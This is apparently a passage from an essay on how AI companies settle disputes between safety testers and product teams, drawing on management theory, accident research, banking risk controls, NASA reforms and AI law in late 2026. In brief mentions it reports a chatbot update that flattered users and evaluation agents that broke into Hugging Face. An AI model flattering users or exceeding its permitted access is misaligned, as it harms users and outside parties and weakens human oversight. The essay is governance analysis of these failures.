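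French businesses that employ and train long-term unemployed people offer a closer comparison. Social workers want time to counsel them, while production supervisors want them on the production line. Battilana and her colleagues found that some of these businesses did well both socially and financially while keeping the two groups of staff separate. Those businesses held regular meetings, which the researchers called "spaces of negotiation", where the two groups discussed each trade-off until they agreed.

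Testers and product managers could meet in the same way, which might have prevented some of the disputes over launches. But these meetings take time, which the company in the test case doesn't have. If the teams haven't agreed by next week, the product team gets its way unless the company has decided in advance to delay a launch when they disagree.

*Organizing logic multiplicity in hybrid organizations* (2024), a study of 14 nonprofit microfinance organisations, found that the successful ones had ranked their aims explicitly. This comes closest to the rule Jensen asked for. If safety ranks above usage, the testers should win. But under a strict ranking, the smallest safety concern would outweigh any benefit to users, so the company would also have to decide how serious an objection must be to count. OpenAI's directors already have such a ranking, because they must ignore shareholders' financial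 interests when they decide on safety. However, it applies to the board, which most disputes never reach.

Battilana adds that organisations find it harder to measure social results than financial ones. A Cambodian business that trained disadvantaged people responded by counting how many it hired and promoted, and appointing a full-time director for its social mission. When the figures showed that it had missed its social goals, the board gave them more attention. An AI company could set a similar target for its most vulnerable users alongside its growth target.

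### Is the conflict a paradox?

Some management scholars think companies are wrong to try to settle such conflicts. In 2011 Wendy Smith and Marianne Lewis defined a paradox as "contradictory yet interrelated elements that exist simultaneously and persist over time". On this view, a company should expect the tension to return and learn to live with it. Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2026), in *Responsible AI*, apply the idea to companies that use AI and claim to prove that treating value and responsibility as a trade-off steadily worsens the tension between them.

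The proof fails because it defines a paradox partly as a situation in which no single choice gives both the most value and the least risk, which is true of nearly every ordinary trade-off. For example, a car maker can't build one model that is both the fastest and the most fuel-efficient, and explaining that doesn't require a new theory.

The measure of tension also conflicts with the formula for how tension changes. When a company is choosing a single quantity, such as how widely to deploy a model, tension is the value added by a little more deployment multiplied by the risk it adds. Suppose these are 3 and 3, so tension is 9. A year later, customers have less use for extra deployment and better safeguards have reduced the risk, so the figures are 2 and 1.5, and tension has fallen to 3. If the company then deploys more until added value and added risk are equal again, both will be between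 1.5 and 2, so tension will still be at most 4.

The formula in the proof gives the opposite result. It is

change in tension = |change in added value| × |change in added risk| × an allowance for delay.

The vertical bars turn negative numbers into positive ones, so the formula treats a fall of 1 in added value and a fall of 1.5 in added risk as if both had risen. As a result, it can never produce a fall in tension. Jafari and colleagues don't derive the formula from their definition of tension.

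The delay in the formula comes from companies reacting to conditions that have already changed. This is a real problem, but it would affect a company that accepted the paradox just as much. One strategy Jafari and colleagues recommend is to maximize value while keeping risk below a limit, but someone has to choose that limit, which brings back the trade-off. Twelve specialists rated the framework favorably, but they were judging whether it seemed valid and useful, and Jafari and colleagues accept that it still needs large-scale testing.

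The suggestion that companies treat different uses differently is more practical. In the test case, a company could release the chatbot to a small group first. But the framework places chatbots in a limited-risk category, which mainly calls for notifying users and letting them opt out. People who enjoyed ChatGPT's flattery would not have wanted to opt out.

### What accident research adds

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some technologies will have serious accidents however carefully people run them. These accidents happen when a system is so complex that its parts interact in unexpected ways, and so tightly connected that a fault spreads before anyone can stop it. Extra safety devices may not help, because they add complexity. Perrow thought society should abandon a technology that has these features and could cause a catastrophe, if there are less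 dangerous alternatives.

A flattering chatbot is complex but not very tightly connected, since OpenAI could restore an older version in about a day. The agents that broke into Hugging Face fit Perrow's description better. His theory gives little help to a manager deciding on next week's launch, but is much more useful in the dispute over whether companies should build far more capable models at all.

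A group at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, studied organisations that run dangerous systems with very few accidents, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control. They found that people in these organisations constantly look for small signs of trouble. In a crisis, whoever knows most makes the decisions, whatever their rank, and even a junior sailor on a carrier's deck can stop a landing.

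This research gives the clearest answer in the test case, which is that the company should treat the testers' unease as an early warning and stop until someone has investigated. The comparison with an aircraft carrier is imperfect, though. A false alarm on a carrier causes a delay of a few minutes, while one at an AI company may cause a delay of weeks and drive away some customers. Carrier crews also repeat the same operation thousands of times, which lets them learn which warnings matter. And AI companies can lose staff to faster competitors, a pressure the navy doesn't face.

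In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan explained how an organisation can get used to warning signs. In January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch in very cold weather because the rubber seals might fail. NASA's managers challenged the engineers' data, which was incomplete, and Thiokol's managers withdrew the advice. NASA launched, and all seven astronauts died. Vaughan found that the seals had been damaged on earlier flights. Each time, staff had analysed the damage and accepted it, mostly following NASA's procedures, so the next case seemed normal.

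Vaughan's work suggests that a manager in the test case should ask how the company dealt with similar objections before. OpenAI twice launched a model in 2026 after its offline tests and trials with real users gave conflicting results, and both times it promised to investigate the difference. No disaster followed, which may mean that the offline tests were too strict, or that staff were getting used to ignoring them.

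The night before the Challenger launch, engineers felt that they had to prove the shuttle was unsafe, when normally they had to show that it was safe. If an AI company's testers must prove harm before a fixed date, the product launches by default when their evidence is incomplete. Making the product team prove safety would reverse that default, but no company can prove that a chatbot will never hurt anyone, so someone must still decide how much evidence is enough.

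| Theory | Advice in the test case | What the manager must still decide |
|---|---|---|
| Agency theory | Reward managers for the company's value instead of its usage | Whose estimate of the harm to believe |
| Stakeholder theory | Consider everyone whom the launch could affect | How much each group's interests count |
| Lawrence and Lorsch | Have a knowledgeable go-between bring the dispute into the open | Which side is right |
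| Separate units | Leave the trade-off to a senior executive | How to make it |
| Hybrid organisations | Negotiate, or follow an agreed ranking of aims | How serious an objection must be |
| Paradox theory | Expect the conflict to return, and try a limited release | How much risk to accept |
| Normal accidents | Consider whether to build the technology at all | Whether to launch this version |
| High reliability | Stop and investigate | How many false alarms the company can afford |
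| Vaughan | Check past objections and who has to prove what | How much proof is enough |

### Are AI companies different?

Four features of AI companies might explain why the theories leave so much to the manager's judgment. Drug, aviation and nuclear companies share some of these features.

One reason is that AI safety has no agreed measure, whereas aviation and nuclear power have numerical targets. Under American and European aviation rules, a failure that could destroy an airliner is acceptable only if its chance is below about one in a billion per flight hour. The American nuclear regulator's guideline is one case of serious damage to a reactor's core in 10,000 years of operation. Engineers have to calculate such figures because nobody could wait long enough to observe them. The calculations can be wrong, but they give people something definite to argue about. Drug companies agree with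 regulators before a trial on what it will measure, though rare or slow side effects can still appear years later, as they did with Vioxx.

AI companies have plenty of data but no agreed measure of harm to users. If a company checks 3 million conversations and finds no case of a particular harm, it can be about 95 per cent confident that the harm occurs in fewer than one conversation in a million. ChatGPT handles far more than 3 million conversations a day. It is harder to agree on what counts as harm and to recognise it, especially if it develops over months. People had to set safety targets for airliners, and OpenAI has already set thresholds for help with cyberattacks and biological weapons, so the lack of a measure for flattery or dependence was partly a choice.

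Another possible reason is that AI companies can keep changing a product after testing it. Their researchers study the same thing the company sells, but so do researchers at drug companies, where the molecule in the trial is the one that patients will buy. However, a drug company can't alter the molecule and go on selling it under the old approval, and an aircraft maker needs permission for a major design change. OpenAI retrained GPT-4o several times after its launch. If the product is never finished, the research team will keep having the same argument with the testers.

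AI companies also use their models to develop the next ones, whereas a drug doesn't help to design its successor. Delaying staff access to a new model may therefore slow a company's own research, which gives research teams a reason to side with the product team.

Staff who can take their knowledge to a rival make decisions harder to enforce. Drug companies have this problem to a lesser degree because patents protect their products even if the scientists leave. Aircraft and reactor engineers can change jobs, but a rival would still need a factory and an approved design. AI researchers need chips, which limits where they can go, but a few of them can carry a valuable training method to a competitor in their heads. OpenAI's board found in 2023 that its legal power was of little use when nearly all the staff threatened to leave. Staff mobility helps explain why theories of formal control disappoint,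 but not why they offer no way to choose between two teams. It also isn't unique to AI companies, since law firms and film studios depend on mobile staff too.

The last reason is that much of the harm from AI falls on people outside the company. Nuclear companies have the same problem, since a bad accident could contaminate land for miles around and American law limits what they would have to pay. Airlines have it to a lesser degree, because most of the people at risk are passengers and crew, and the pilots share the risk. When drugs cause harm, the victims are mostly the company's own customers, who can sue. Theories about how a company can serve its owners or coordinate its departments offer little guidance about people who are neither owners nor employees.

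None of the four features is unique to AI companies, though they seldom occur together. The biggest difference in the other three industries is that managers don't make the final decision on a launch. An American drug company whose scientists and marketing staff disagree about a new medicine still needs approval from the Food and Drug Administration, and it must complete the required trials whatever a rival's launch date. The regulator decides how much evidence is enough, a question most of the theories leave open.

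Outside approval doesn't always work. Even in an industry with agreed measures and a powerful regulator, competition can affect how carefully companies check their products. Boeing developed its 737 MAX in a hurry after Airbus began selling a more efficient competitor, and the American aviation regulator let Boeing's own employees do much of the certification work. Two 737 MAX crashes, in 2018 and 2019, killed 346 people.

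### Do companies ignore good advice?

A defender of these theories could reply that they give plenty of guidance, most of it available long before ChatGPT, but companies don't follow it. Holmström and Milgrom published their warning about one-sided rewards in 1991, yet OpenAI set its target for daily users in 2025. The Berkeley group had described organisations that defer to expertise, but OpenAI's managers overruled the people they employed to judge ChatGPT's tone. Vaughan had described how warning signs come to seem normal, and OpenAI's staff let a cyber evaluation continue after tracing suspicious activity to it.

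This argument is strong because, in the test case, several theories favour the same modest step of delaying the launch briefly and finding out what is bothering the testers. A manager doesn't need an exact weight for every stakeholder to see that a week's delay does little harm compared with a product that may encourage delusions in thousands of people. When the answer is that clear, the company is responsible for the failure.

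Decoupling and amoral drift could explain why companies ignore such advice. These explanations help predict what a company will do, but they don't help a manager who sincerely wants to do better.

A company can't simply follow the literature, because the theories conflict, and a manager who has already decided to launch can usually find a respectable one that supports her. High-reliability researchers admire backup systems, while Perrow warns that backups can cause accidents. USA Today's shared bonus for growth helped its units cooperate, but under Holmström and Milgrom's model, such a bonus could lead staff to neglect whatever growth doesn't measure.

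The evidence also comes mostly from other kinds of organisation, and researchers often measured success by profit or survival. Few AI companies have followed any of this advice long enough to show whether it works, so both sides of the argument could be partly right. The theories give more guidance on who should take part in decisions, what they should know and how the company should pay them than on whether to launch or wait.

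OpenAI has adopted some of the advice since the Hugging Face break-in. Its new safety rules let staff halt a model quickly, a power much like the one the Berkeley group found on aircraft carriers.

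## Which arrangements might work better, and what is the evidence?

Most proposals for managing these conflicts come from industries such as banking and spaceflight, which have had more time to learn from their disasters. AI companies have tried few of these proposals for long, so nearly all the evidence comes from elsewhere, and some of it is weaker than the proposals' popularity suggests.

### A risk officer with no product to launch

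Many banks divide responsibility for risk into "three lines of defence". *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) describes how an AI company could do the same. The managers who run research and products form the first line, and they are responsible for the risks because they are closest to them. Lawyers, compliance staff and the chief risk officer's team form the second line, which helps and challenges those managers. Internal auditors form the third line, which checks the other two and reports to the board of directors.

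A chief risk officer would matter most in disputes over launches. When OpenAI's testers disliked the flattering GPT-4o update, they had to persuade managers who were also responsible for the product. A risk officer with no usage target could have argued their case as an equal of the head of ChatGPT, though she might still have lost.

The best data on risk officers come from banks. Ellul and Yerramilli (*Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, 2012) studied 72 American banks that held 78 per cent of the country's banking assets in 2007. They scored the strength of each bank's risk management every year. A bank scored higher if it had a chief risk officer, and if that officer was a senior executive and was paid well compared with other executives. It also scored higher if the board's risk committee met often and included an independent director with financial experience.

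Ellul and Yerramilli then measured each bank's "tail risk" the following year, meaning the average fall in its share price on the worst 5 per cent of trading days. The typical fall was 4.7 per cent. A bank whose score was one standard deviation higher (enough to lift an average bank above roughly five-sixths of the others) had 5.4 per cent less tail risk. When they compared each bank with itself over time, the difference was 13.2 per cent. These reductions are modest but worthwhile, as shareholders would lose 4.1 to 4.4 per cent on a typical bad day instead of 4.7.

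A cautious bank may hire a strong risk officer and take fewer risks without the officer causing the lower risk. Ellul and Yerramilli think a bank's caution and its risk officer both reduce risk, and their statistical tests suggest that changes in a bank's appetite for risk can't explain the whole result. But they found that the banks with the worst losses in the 1998 Russian crisis did not strengthen their risk management more than other banks afterwards. This seems to reflect a lasting culture that shapes both a bank's risks and its controls.

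Appointing a chief risk officer achieves little by itself. The share of these banks with one rose from 40 per cent in 1994 to 100 per cent by 2008, but this did not prevent the financial crisis. Even in 2009, the officer was among the five best-paid executives at fewer than half of the banks. An AI company that appointed a junior risk officer to please investors would be a clear example of decoupling.

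Tail risk also measures losses to the bank's own shareholders. An AI company's risk officer would need a written duty to consider harm the company will never pay for, or she might focus on preventing lawsuits.

### Auditing the tests

A board that hears about risk only from executives can't tell how far to trust them. In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, Schuett (2023) proposes a permanent team inside the company that reports to the board instead of management. The team would read documents, interview people and sit in on meetings to check whether the company's evaluations are reliable and whether staff follow the safety framework. Staff could also report concerns to the team in confidence.

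Auditors could be useful without a feel for a chatbot's tone. Anyone who had asked OpenAI for the test matching each of its published rules would have found that there was none for sycophancy. The audit would have had to happen months earlier, though, because audits are too slow to settle an argument a week before a launch.

The three lines model is standard practice in many industries. In a 2015 survey of 14,518 internal auditors around the world, three-quarters said that their organisation followed it. Yet Schuett found no high-quality study of whether the model as a whole reduces risk. There is some evidence that internal audit by itself does. In a survey of 37 multinational companies in Germany, managers of audited units reported a bigger fall in risk than managers of unaudited units. But these were the managers' own impressions, and people who have just been through an audit may want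 to believe that it helped.

Schuett expects three difficulties. Executives can find informal ways to influence the auditors, few people know both auditing and AI, and an audit that finds a serious flaw could delay a release by weeks or months. An older complaint from bankers is that "when there are several people in charge—no one really is". A product manager who knows that two more groups will check her work may check it less carefully herself.

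### A right to stop a launch

Safety staff could instead have the power to stop a launch. NASA considered this after it lost the shuttle Columbia in 2003. Foam from the fuel tank had struck the wing at launch. Engineers asked for pictures of the damage, managers refused, and all seven astronauts died during re-entry.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) found that NASA had never made its safety staff independent, although the investigators of the Challenger disaster had asked for this in 1986. NASA had created a safety office at headquarters, but the safety offices at its space centres still got most of their money from the programmes they were checking. Government auditors had complained about this in 1990.

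In 2002 a task force suggested giving an independent safety body one of "three keys", so that no shuttle could launch without its consent. The investigators thought this imperfect and recommended an independent technical authority with a broader role. According to the text published by Spaceflight Now, the authority would set technical standards, have sole power to grant exceptions to them, decide what counted as an anomaly, and verify for itself that a shuttle was ready. Headquarters would fund it directly. "The programme should not be deciding its own margins," one of the investigators, Stephen Turcotte, said in an article by the aviation journalist Graham Warwick.

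For an AI company, the power to grant exceptions and decide how to respond to anomalies might matter more than the veto. OpenAI in effect granted itself an exception when it launched GPT-5.6 Sol even though the model did worse on a self-harm test. In June 2026, the staff who traced suspicious activity to a cyber evaluation advised against stopping it as unnecessary, and the break-in at Hugging Face followed. An independent authority with these powers would have made both decisions.

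The Columbia Accident Investigation Board compared NASA with three successful safety programmes. The US Navy's nuclear propulsion programme keeps authority over technical requirements away from managers who worry about cost and schedule. When the board reported, the programme had run reactors for more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident. Its director serves at least eight years, whereas OpenAI's leaders appoint the Safety Advisory Group for one year at a time. SUBSAFE, which the Navy set up after losing the submarine Thresher in 1963, has a separate organisation that checks whether submarines meet its safety requirements, and programme managers can't change a requirement without that organisation's approval. The Aerospace Corporation independently verifies the US Air Force's rockets before launch. Those rockets failed 2.9 per cent of the time, compared with 14.6 per cent for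 commercial ones. Verification may not explain all of that difference, because a customer that pays for it probably pays for better engineering too.

NASA's experience was mixed. SpaceNews reported that its administrator, Sean O'Keefe, called the technical authority one of the most difficult recommendations and appointed a retired admiral to build it. NASA then delegated the authority to selected experts whose funding did not come from the projects they checked. Some outside reviewers of NASA's return to flight wrote, in comments published by SpaceRef, that poor leadership had made the effort longer and more expensive than necessary. By 2008 NASA had settled on a compromise. According to NASA's *Technical Authority FAQs*, these experts belong to a space centre's engineering department, which appraises their work, and are funded separately from the project. They still sit on the project's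 review boards, so they stay informed about the project.

In June 2006, NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety both opposed launching the shuttle Discovery because foam could still break off. The administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them. They accepted his decision because the crew could shelter in the space station if the shuttle was damaged, and Discovery came home safely. Unlike in 2003, when engineers' worries did not reach the managers running the mission, the objections reached the administrator and went on the record, but neither official had the power to block the launch.

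The shuttle flew 22 times after Columbia without losing another crew, but that is too few flights to show whether the reforms helped. It had lost two crews in its first 113 flights, and at that rate the chance of 22 safe flights in a row was about 68 per cent.

Someone with a veto may also block too many launches, because she will be blamed for a disaster but get little credit for a good launch. If the chief executive can fire her, she may block too few.

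A temporary stop would limit the damage from both. For example, the head of safety could halt any launch for two weeks, and only the board's safety committee could extend the halt. In the earlier example of 100 updates, a permanent veto blocked eight of the ten bad ones, but also 18 good ones. If an investigation during the temporary stop reaches the right answer 90 per cent of the time, the company would block about seven bad updates and only two good ones, though all 26 would be briefly delayed.

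The stop should not depend on a sympathetic executive. Harold Gehman, who chaired the Columbia investigation, warned that cost and schedule pressures would return within about 18 months. In remarks reported by SpaceNews, he said NASA shouldn't have to rely on top managers to step in when the pressures returned.

### Reserving compute by a published formula

None of this would get a safety team more chips. OpenAI's promise of 20 per cent of its compute failed partly because nobody told the Superalignment team how to calculate it. A better promise would specify what the percentage applies to, over what period, what counts towards it and who checks. For instance, a company could commit at least 5 per cent of the chip-hours it uses each quarter to research into controlling future models, and publish the actual figure. The allotment would grow with the company, and the team would not have to argue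 for chips each time it wanted to run an experiment.

The definition of safety research would be the weak point. Suppose the company uses 1,000 units of compute and must spend 50 of them on safety research. It already spends 30 on monitoring its agents and 15 on training its chatbot to refuse dangerous requests. If both count, it can keep its promise by adding five units. To prevent this, monitoring and work on the next release would need separate budgets.

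Executives could also hand over old chips, or offer compute only while customers are asleep, which wouldn't work for an experiment that needs thousands of chips for a month. And a small team may not have enough good ideas to use 50 units of compute. Letting the team save unused compute for a few quarters, or lend it to outside researchers, would reduce the waste.

No leading AI company is known to have published such a formula and kept to it, so there is no direct evidence that it works. Without one, safety offices can end up depending for money on the managers they are supposed to question, as NASA's did. A formula could also protect long-shot research like Jerry Tworek's, provided that someone other than the head of the main research programme chose some of the projects.

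### Separate teams for building and checking

In *Data-Centric Governance* (2023), McGregor and Hostetler propose splitting the development of an AI system among four teams. A product team sets the requirements, a data team collects examples for training and testing, and a solution team builds the system. A verification team then tests it on examples the builders have never seen, and can block its release.

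They also predict that when a company merges product and verification, the product side tends to prevail because it is closer to the revenue, and that builders who check their own work tend to change the requirements to match what the system can do. OpenAI took a step toward this kind of merger in August 2025, when it put most of the team that judged ChatGPT's tone under the head of post-training.

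The paper illustrates its advice with two invented companies, one of which does everything right and prospers, so those stories are not evidence. It has better evidence for keeping test data away from developers, who can easily be misled by results on test material they pick themselves. In a contest that Facebook launched in 2019, teams wrote programs to detect faked videos. The program that came first on videos made by Facebook got about 83 per cent right, but on videos from real users it got about 57 per cent right and fell to 905th place. The eventual winner's accuracy also fell, from about 82 to 65 per cent.

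This arrangement works best when someone has already specified what the system must not do. A verification team with a list of agreed tests would have passed the GPT-4o update that flattered users, because sycophancy wasn't on the list. McGregor and Hostetler also apply their method to products and advise companies to keep research programmes separate, but the most alarming incidents of 2026 happened before launch, during research and testing.

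### Working inside the product team

Safety staff who work alongside developers hear about problems while there is still time to fix them. Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos (2026), in *Engaged AI Governance*, tried a version of this at a start-up that makes AI training tools for industry and has about ten people in development and related roles. In November 2025, eight of them spent 90 minutes turning 14 requirements of the EU's AI Act into practical tasks. Jarvers was also the company's AI governance officer, so he was evaluating his own work, and the participants were giving their opinions to a colleague. An outside facilitator and an academic co-author reduced this problem but couldn't remove it.

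The workshop went well where the AI Act required something the developers already wanted. The Act requires some systems to keep logs, and the developers wanted logs to find out why customers were getting errors, so they installed one tool for both purposes. They were much less keen on technical documentation and formal risk management, which they thought served auditors more than users. One participant said governance now seemed "less like a necessary evil".

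Still, seven of the eight agreed afterwards that governance competed with product improvements for time and resources. Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos followed the results for only eight weeks. The company's products weren't in the law's high-risk category, and nobody at the workshop was trying to stop a launch. The study shows that developers will help with safety work they find useful, but it doesn't cover most of the disputes that end in resignations.

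The American aviation regulator authorises some Boeing employees to approve parts of an aircraft's design on its behalf. In a 2016 company survey of these employees, which a congressional committee published after the 737 MAX crashes, 39 per cent of respondents said they had felt undue pressure, and 29 per cent worried about the consequences of reporting it. The survey doesn't show that they approved anything unsafe as a result.

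More troublingly, the committee found that at least four of these employees knew about a simulator test in which a pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to a fault in the system later involved in both crashes. The pilot judged the outcome catastrophic. These employees had knowledge that an outside inspector lacks, but none of them told the regulator, and the rules didn't clearly require them to.

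In 2020 Congress banned companies from interfering with such employees and gave the regulator a say in their appointment. Boeing also moved them under separate managers. An expert panel reported in 2024 that the new reporting lines had reduced opportunities to pressure them, but that the company could still retaliate through their pay and their ranking for layoffs.

An AI company faces the same choice between independence and knowledge. Suppose that embedded staff learn of 80 per cent of serious faults in time but press the matter only 40 per cent of the time, because their manager wants to launch. A separate team learns of 40 per cent and presses 80 per cent of those. Each arrangement stops 32 per cent of the faults. If embedded staff can also pass what they know to the separate team, the result is much better:

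| Arrangement | Faults the checkers learn of in time | Share they press | Faults stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded staff alone | 80% | 40% | 32% |
| Separate team alone | 40% | 80% | 32% |
| Separate team, with embedded staff who pass on 70% of what they learn | 74% | 80% | 59% |

These invented figures assume that the two groups find faults independently, and the result depends on the 70 per cent. For the simulator test at Boeing, that figure was zero. NASA's 2008 compromise probably offers the best chance of raising it. Under a similar arrangement, safety staff would attend the product team's meetings, but someone outside that team would set their pay, appraise their work and decide on their next job.

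### Letting outsiders in

Unlike a company's internal auditors, outside auditors don't work for the company, but they often lack context. Schuett points out that a company may also not want to show them sensitive research, and that they see only a snapshot. He regards external audit as an addition to internal audit, not a replacement.

It also matters who pays them. In an experiment published in 2013, the economist Esther Duflo and three colleagues studied 473 factories with the environmental regulator in Gujarat, India. Each factory normally chose and paid its own pollution auditor. For a randomly selected group, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory was within the legal limit, and the factories in this group cut their pollution.

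This is stronger evidence than anything from the banks or NASA, because the factories that got the new system were chosen at random. But rechecking someone's judgement that a model is safe is much harder than measuring a chimney's smoke again a few days later.

McGregor and Hostetler want independent "evaluation authorities" to keep secret tests for whole categories of AI products, much as a testing laboratory certifies electrical goods. Such an authority could have run a sycophancy test on every company's chatbot. It would have more trouble testing a company's most advanced internal models, which few outsiders can access.

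Anthropic has promised to let evaluators such as METR work inside the company, and OpenAI brought METR in after the Hugging Face break-in. Working inside gives outside evaluators some of the knowledge that embedded staff have. But they still depend on employees to tell them where to look, and employees may be more careful about what they say since OpenAI's dismissals of October 2026. A company can also end a voluntary arrangement when it becomes inconvenient.

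A regulator can insist on access and hold rivals to the same rules, which no arrangement inside one company can do. Regulation is therefore the only one of these proposals that could do much about the dispute over pace. But the regulator needs its own experts. American aviation officials relied on Boeing's employees partly because they didn't have enough experts of their own.

### What the law requires in late 2026

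Lawmakers have mostly told companies to describe their internal governance and left them to design it.

| Law | Position in December 2026 | What it requires inside the company |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | A published safety framework, which the company must follow |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Largely the same as California |
| The EU's AI Act | Duties in force since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 | Assessment and reduction of serious risks, with details in a voluntary code |

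SB 53 requires large developers to explain in their frameworks how they review their risk assessments before they release a model or use it extensively inside the company. They must also describe their use of outside assessors and the governance practices that ensure staff carry out the framework. The law doesn't require a chief risk officer, an internal audit or a right to stop a launch, so a company could comply with a framework that lets its chief executive settle every disagreement.

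New York's law will create an office within the state's financial regulator to oversee developers, and will require developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours. Neither state's law guarantees safety teams any compute.

The EU goes furthest, though mainly through its code of practice for general-purpose AI. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft have signed the code, while Meta refused and must show that it complies with the AI Act in another way. When Schuett last revised his article in 2024, he could say only that the code might cover internal audit. The final version does, and it comes close to the three lines of defence. Signatories can meet its requirement on responsibilities by giving the board oversight of risk, making managers responsible for the risks their work creates, and having an internal audit team or something equivalent check the whole process. The code also calls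 for companies to give the people who manage these risks enough staff, money, information and compute, but it doesn't specify how much is enough. It also calls for independent outside evaluation of many new models.

The code also calls for a senior executive to support and monitor risk management, and says this person should not be responsible for research or product development. At OpenAI, Mia Glaese is vice-president of both research and safety, so the company would need to give the risk role to somebody else.
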